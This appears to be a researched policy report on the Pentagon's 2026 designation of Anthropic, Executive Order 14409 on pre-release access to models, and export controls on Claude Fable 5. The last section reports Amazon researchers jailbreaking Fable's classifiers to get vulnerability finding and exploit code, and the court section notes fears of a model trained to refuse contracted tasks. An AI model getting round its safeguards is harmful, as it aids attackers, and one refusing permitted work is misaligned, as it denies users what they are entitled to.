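In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

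Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, where a mistake could be grave. He described surveillance as a legal problem as well as a technical one, because Anthropic believed AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule out the surveillance Anthropic was worried about. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

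Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore largely about who would set limits on these uses. Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract, while the Pentagon wanted to be bound only by the law.

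### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

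These threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

The second threat was also legally doubtful. Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, so Hegseth would have had to use the act's power over contracts to change the terms of sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order placed under the act if the customer will not meet its regular terms, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide the question.

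On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Trump replied on social media the next day, about an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every agency to stop using its technology at once, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

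Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "per POTUS" (the president).

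The formal letters are dated 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Meanwhile Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, was still trying to agree a contract. He had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a 2 March memo, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

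### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models from the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it announced further wording in early March against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

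Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the Pentagon later cited in court. The published wording relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI had accepted that government rules would set most of the limits, which Anthropic had refused to accept. Even so, the contract mentioned the same two subjects, which makes it harder to believe that any written limit on them would endanger military operations.

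### What the designation statutes require

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes that differ in wording and in the court that hears a challenge.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, take data from or otherwise "manipulate" covered technology |
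| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on its national security systems | Exclude the supplier from its covered purchases of information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and time to respond, with an exception for urgent national security needs |
| Where the supplier sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
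| Latest ruling for Anthropic's case | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require officials to notify Congress and to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Pentagon instructions issued in 2012, after Congress passed the earlier statute, describe the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

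Officials had rarely used these powers before. The legal publication Lawfare identified one publicly reported case, from September 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes Anthropic's designation as the first given to an American company.

The government later admitted that Hegseth had no statutory basis for ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The Justice Department told the California court that the § 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and a contractor that relied on the Justice Department's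 position risked offending its most important customer.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation while the case went on. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

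On 27 August Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial. She gave several grounds:

1. Retaliation. The administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's memo gave as one reason for the increased risk that Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".
2. Lack of due process. The Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government labelled it a threat and barred it from federal work. The government showed no emergency that would justify skipping this.
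3. The definition. Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms.
4. Missing steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that officials had considered any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, yet the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.
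5. Pretext. Michael wrote his four-page justification one business day after Hegseth had ordered the result.

Lin rejected Anthropic's argument, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using a product. Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A president might therefore be able to give a similar instruction for a lawful reason.

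Her ruling set aside the designation and led to a permanent injunction. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and officials could still end Anthropic's contracts by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

### The Washington rulings

On 8 April, however, a three-judge panel of the other court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California injunction therefore gave contractors only partial relief, and they still had duties under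 § 4713, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explained.

On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the statutory definition.

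Much of this depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read it as "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer can manipulate its own model without any hostile purpose. Section 3252 uses the narrower word "subvert" and requires an adversary, so the Washington majority could say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

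The different wording only partly explains the different rulings, because the majority also rejected constitutional claims similar to those Lin had accepted. The judges also disagreed about the danger. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new model first. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply an altered update. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

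The majority is right that a developer can train a model to refuse things the contract allows, and that testers might miss it. But any AI supplier could do this. Anthropic differed from the others in its argument with the Pentagon, and neither court found that it had ever tried to sabotage a government system. The two sides disagree about how much evidence officials need before they can call an ordinary supplier a risk.

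Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, either through the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

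The § 4713 designation stands for now. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

The government holds that elected leaders, acting within the law, decide how the military fights, and that a private company should have no veto. The argument is strongest in an emergency, when a commander under attack may not have time to ask a company for permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon in court. In a statement for the institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,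 Thayer (2026) objected to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. But that reason does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for private customers. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that cancelling Anthropic's own contracts would still leave it in the supply chain as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this concern, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with it.

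Anthropic argues that the administration punished it for its views on AI safety. The government replied that it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract terms, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. That plausibly explains why the government ended the contract. But the Pentagon granted Anthropic security clearances while the same limits were in force, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. In their posts, Trump and Hegseth also wrote much more about Anthropic's politics and attitude than about the security of its software.

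### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-linked clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

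These are the company's own figures, and the full measures were in force for only about four weeks. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The actual loss is probably well below the estimate, but the designation that survived still affects defence work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement and to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Anthropic's technology.

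The Pentagon gave up a model its secretary had praised, and its contractors had to work out where they had used it. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis with no clear guidance". Their members feared the government might do the same to them without findings or process.

The administration soon wanted Anthropic's help again. On 7 April the company announced a project to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the National Security Agency and NASA were already starting to use the model. Lin took these dealings as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. But relations remained unstable, and in June the administration used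 export controls against Anthropic's models.

### Which way the pressure pushed safety practice

Federal buying in 2025 and 2026 mostly pushed developers to give up control over how the military uses their models. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, a developer that wants to sell AI services to the Pentagon has to accept any lawful use, even one it believes the model can't perform safely. The treatment of Anthropic showed other developers that they could lose far more than one contract by refusing. According to Hegseth, the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

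Whether this makes AI less safe depends partly on how much one trusts the law and the Pentagon's testing. The armed forces have rules on autonomous weapons and know their operations better than a software company does. But a developer may know better where its model fails, and Amodei based his objection to autonomous warfare on Anthropic's training and testing of Claude. A contract that permits every lawful use gives the developer no formal way to apply that knowledge after the sale.

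The Washington ruling could affect other companies, because the majority counted Claude's refusals as support for the designation. The National Law Review's article notes that officials could now use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. A cautious developer might respond by training the models it sells to agencies to refuse fewer requests.

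A developer can meet many federal demands by offering a separate government version of its model, without weakening the safeguards on the version it sells to everyone else. Claude Gov, Anthropic's government version, already had looser limits than the commercial model. The refusals that the government cited most often happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service to suit the agency's work.

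## The June 2026 order on early access to frontier models

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its systems, the company introduced a model so good at finding software flaws that the White House began planning how to get early access to such models. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before other outsiders get them. The order does not require developers to take part, and it disclaims any power to license AI models. Officials finished the detailed terms by early August and have refused to publish them.

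### Why the White House wanted to see models first

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That total is Anthropic's own figure. The model could also work out how to exploit such flaws, which saves hackers considerable time, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI also announced a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company.

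A model like this helps defenders and attackers alike, so it matters who gets it first. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can exploit flaws before software makers write patches and their customers install them. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos to about 50 organisations at first. It widened access to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Anthropic was running this system by itself, and the government had an obvious interest in who got access because it had its own networks to protect.

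Administration officials disagreed about how much control the government should have over new models. In late April, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, Tom's Hardware reported, and some officials publicly compared their plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drug companies may sell a medicine.

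Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his movement urged him to require testing of advanced models (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* also describes a faction in the administration, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that took the risks seriously and wanted an order signed.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

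By the third week of May, the plan was voluntary. A leaked draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days and already contained the disclaimer about licensing. On 20 May, the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

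Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called him that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing and slow American companies down. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order overnight, although Zuckerberg's company was on the guest list.

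Officials kept working on the text. A government list of records includes a seven-page draft dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, without the executives.

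The main change was to cut the access window from 90 days to 30, which addressed the complaint about delay and made the reviewers' job more manageable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials could have six models to examine at once under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window. But the shorter window did little to ease the fear of licensing, because developers could feel just as obliged to wait 30 days as 90.

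The shorter period is worse for security. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's makers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Thirty days is enough to find many serious flaws, but probably not enough to get patches onto the computers of every hospital and water company.

### What the order says

Trump's order names no statute as its source of power, only "the Constitution and the laws" in general. It can manage without one because it gives instructions to agencies and invites developers to take part. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has these main parts:

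- **The clearinghouse.** Section 2(d) tells the Treasury to form a body that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps to distribute patches. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. Companies take part voluntarily.
- **The benchmark.** Section 3(a) tells officials to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
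- **The designation.** The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
- **The access window.** Under section 3(b), a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets and property.
- **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose together which other organisations get the model early.
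- **The bar on licensing.** Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Frazier and Rozenshtein wondered why the Treasury, and not CISA or NIST, would run a cybersecurity body, and suggested that Bessent's influence might explain it. The NSA is easier to understand as a choice, because it specialises in hacking and much of what it knows about foreign hackers is secret. But it also breaks into foreign computers, and could use the kind of flaws abroad that it helps to fix at home. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that the order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for. Press reports suggested that officials would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities before a release.

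The new threshold is secret, unlike the compute threshold in Biden's order, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether it applies. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's definition.

Under the order, the government would get a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports often described this simply as 30 days before the model's release. The partners would have the model before the public did, but the order does not say for how long. A developer that went through the whole process could therefore wait well over a month to release its model to the public.

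### One model's route through the process

Suppose a developer called Alder has nearly finished a model and wants to sell it to the public in September. Under the order, the process would go roughly like this:

1. In early June, Alder asks whether the model would be covered. It is free not to ask. Nothing in the order stops the NSA from designating a model without a request, though, as Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, pointed out.
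2. Officials run the classified tests. Alder does not know the threshold, and officials share their assessment only "as appropriate". The order gives them no deadline for an answer.
3. If the model falls below the threshold, Alder can release it and the rest of the process does not apply.
4. If the NSA's director designates the model, Alder can give the government access. Say it does so for the whole 30 days, starting on 1 July. Officials look for dangerous abilities and for flaws in the software that the model can attack.
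5. At the start of August, the model goes to partners that Alder and the government have chosen, perhaps a bank, a power company and the maker of an operating system. They use it to find flaws in their own systems, and the clearinghouse helps to get patches out.
6. In September, Alder releases the model. It needs no certificate, and the order gives nobody the power to refuse one.

If officials asked Alder in late August to wait another month, the order would let Alder refuse. But section 5(a) leaves the agencies' existing legal powers in place, so the officials could still have export controls to use or contracts to withhold. If they treated Alder unfairly, it would have no claim under the order, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

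### The August deadline and the meeting with companies

Officials had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. The White House announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle, so it may have been a few weeks late. The benchmark and the voluntary framework, which sets the detailed terms of access, were due by 1 August.

On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). That appears to be true, since Bot Mutiny reported that the government's list of records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The official's statement did not cover the NSA's benchmark, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the framework as the last action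 the order required.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, and on 4 August the White House went through the finished version with staff from those and other companies. The others included Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), and Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but, according to Semafor, would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

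### What is known about the terms

The order is the only official text that outsiders can read. Most other public information comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the August meetings and spoke to Curi of Axios. The table lists these two kinds of evidence separately.

| Subject | What the order says | What unnamed sources reported | What is still not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined | The threshold, and whether dangers other than hacking count |
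| Open models | Nothing specific | Excluded, with no restriction on them after release | Whether officials will review them in some other way |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials prefer models that are nearly ready for release | How long a decision on coverage can take |
| Security | "Appropriate" rules on secrecy, insiders and property | Limits on staff access, high-security storage and detailed logs | What happens if someone leaks or steals a model |
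| Reviewers | The NSA's director designates covered models | Officials from across the administration do the review | Who settles a disagreement |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | No clear answer on whether foreign governments qualify | The criteria and the names |

The reported definition may be wider than the order's, because "national security risks" could include biological weapons, or it may just be a loose description of the same thing. The preference for nearly finished models makes sense for testing, since early versions can behave differently. But it also means that officials see a model after the developer has planned its launch, so giving them more time would disrupt those plans.

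Leaving out open models is the strangest of the reported terms for safety. Early access would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that a voluntary framework was never going to work on Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. That is a fair point about Moonshot, but American companies publish weights too, and the White House could have invited them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear a few closed companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

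The claim that the framework amounts to licensing is an inference, and nobody has reported a term that makes a developer wait for approval. The Center for American Progress bases its argument on the administration's actions in June, when it restricted models from Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also treats those events as proof that the order had set up a "de facto involuntary" approval system. The events are good evidence of how officials treat developers, but they happened more than a month before the framework was finished, so they cannot show what it requires.

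### The fight over publication

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts or how officials choose partners.

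Secrecy also favours the companies that were at the meeting. Semafor reported industry concern that firms without a briefing would stay out because they did not know what they were joining. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. Fortune (2026) quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, as saying, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

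The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it wanted a quick answer partly because Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said Gold Eagle needed. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. By mid-September, the White House science office had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

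Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

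According to Bot Mutiny, the government withheld the framework itself under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and the government's internal deliberations. The claim that it is classified fits badly with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The exemption for internal deliberations is odd if this is the text that officials went through with OpenAI and Microsoft, since neither company is part of the government. Some passages may well be classified, but the government also claimed that it could not release any part separately. A judge can reject those claims and order the government to disclose some or all of the text.

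CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same on 13 October.

### Why companies welcomed an order that could not compel them

OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access to its covered models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic, which was suing the administration at the time, called it "an important step". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

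These companies gave up little by agreeing. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the Commerce Department's testers see unreleased models since 2024, and Anthropic was already releasing Mythos in stages to chosen partners. The detailed terms had not been written yet, and Tillipman pointed out that participating companies would help write them. She also thought accepting a voluntary system was the best argument against a compulsory one.

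That last explanation does not fit OpenAI very well, because the company was asking for mandatory testing at the same time. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that OpenAI's policy paper called for CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, for independent audits, and for whistleblower protection. The Decoder suspected both real concern and self-interest, since large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

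Tillipman's main explanation was that these companies sell to the government and want to sell more. They had just watched a contract dispute turn into a government-wide ban on Anthropic. In August, a person familiar with the discussions similarly told Axios that the framework relied on companies that wanted to be in the government's "good graces".

She also described how agencies could make participation compulsory without a new law. An official buying an AI system for a hospital network usually cannot test its hacking ability, so a supplier that has been through the NSA's process looks like the safer choice. An agency might at first score such suppliers higher when it compares bids, and later refuse to consider anyone else. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, developed similarly. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical necessity for suppliers, and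 only later got its own statute.

Tillipman was making a prediction in June, when agencies did not yet have a framework to write into their contracts. But a presidential memorandum issued within days of the order gave the prediction some support. It directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

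### Too weak, about right, or a gatekeeper

Senator Bernie Sanders called the order "voluntary" and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". He has a point, because the text lets a developer skip the process, or take part and ignore the findings, without penalty, so the order would work best on companies that were already cooperating.

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft as about the mildest response the government could make to a serious risk. They acknowledged that participating developers would release their models later than others, that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to favour some companies, and that a voluntary programme could become the model for a mandatory one. They considered these drawbacks acceptable, arguing that without an agreed process, officials would get access through private arrangements that changed from case to case, and the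 White House would improvise something much harsher after a major AI-assisted attack.

This is a strong argument for having a process, but it depends on the rules being settled and known. The order Trump signed keeps most of what Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted, with a shorter window. Hiding the framework then removed much of the benefit, because a company that was not involved still faces rules it cannot see.

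Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considered the voluntary label a "fiction" from the start. On the day of the signing, he warned that such open-ended orders could give officials influence over other parts of AI development, including what models may say. After the August meeting, he told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried more about the trusted partners, because officials could use early access to punish companies they were in conflict with.

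Neither critic has shown that officials have used the framework this way, and its secrecy would make that hard to show. Two proposals could reduce some of the danger while keeping the tests confidential. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the general standards and the NSA add the classified details separately. Tech Policy Press suggested public screening criteria, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

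The bar on licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It says only that "this section" does not authorise a licensing system, so it does not limit what officials do under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

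## Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order rested on a statute, although it is doubtful that the statute covers chatbots. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, although it had received no order.

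### From the release of Fable 5 to the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the answer if a request looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

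Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company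 only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

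### Why Americans lost the model too

Lutnick's order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because export law depends on who the user is as well as where they are. For example, a Canadian in Chicago on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not.

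The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep some of the researchers best able to fix the problem away from the model.

The focus on foreigners does not match the danger well, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggested that this focus was probably a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available. That seems the most likely explanation. The Commerce Department has no general power to take an AI model away from American customers, but it got the same result with a rule about foreigners.

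### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much less capable model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into Fable's safety margin and had not unlocked any of the hacking abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

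According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings as saying the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and in its first statement it mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The government has not published evidence for this, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two accounts.

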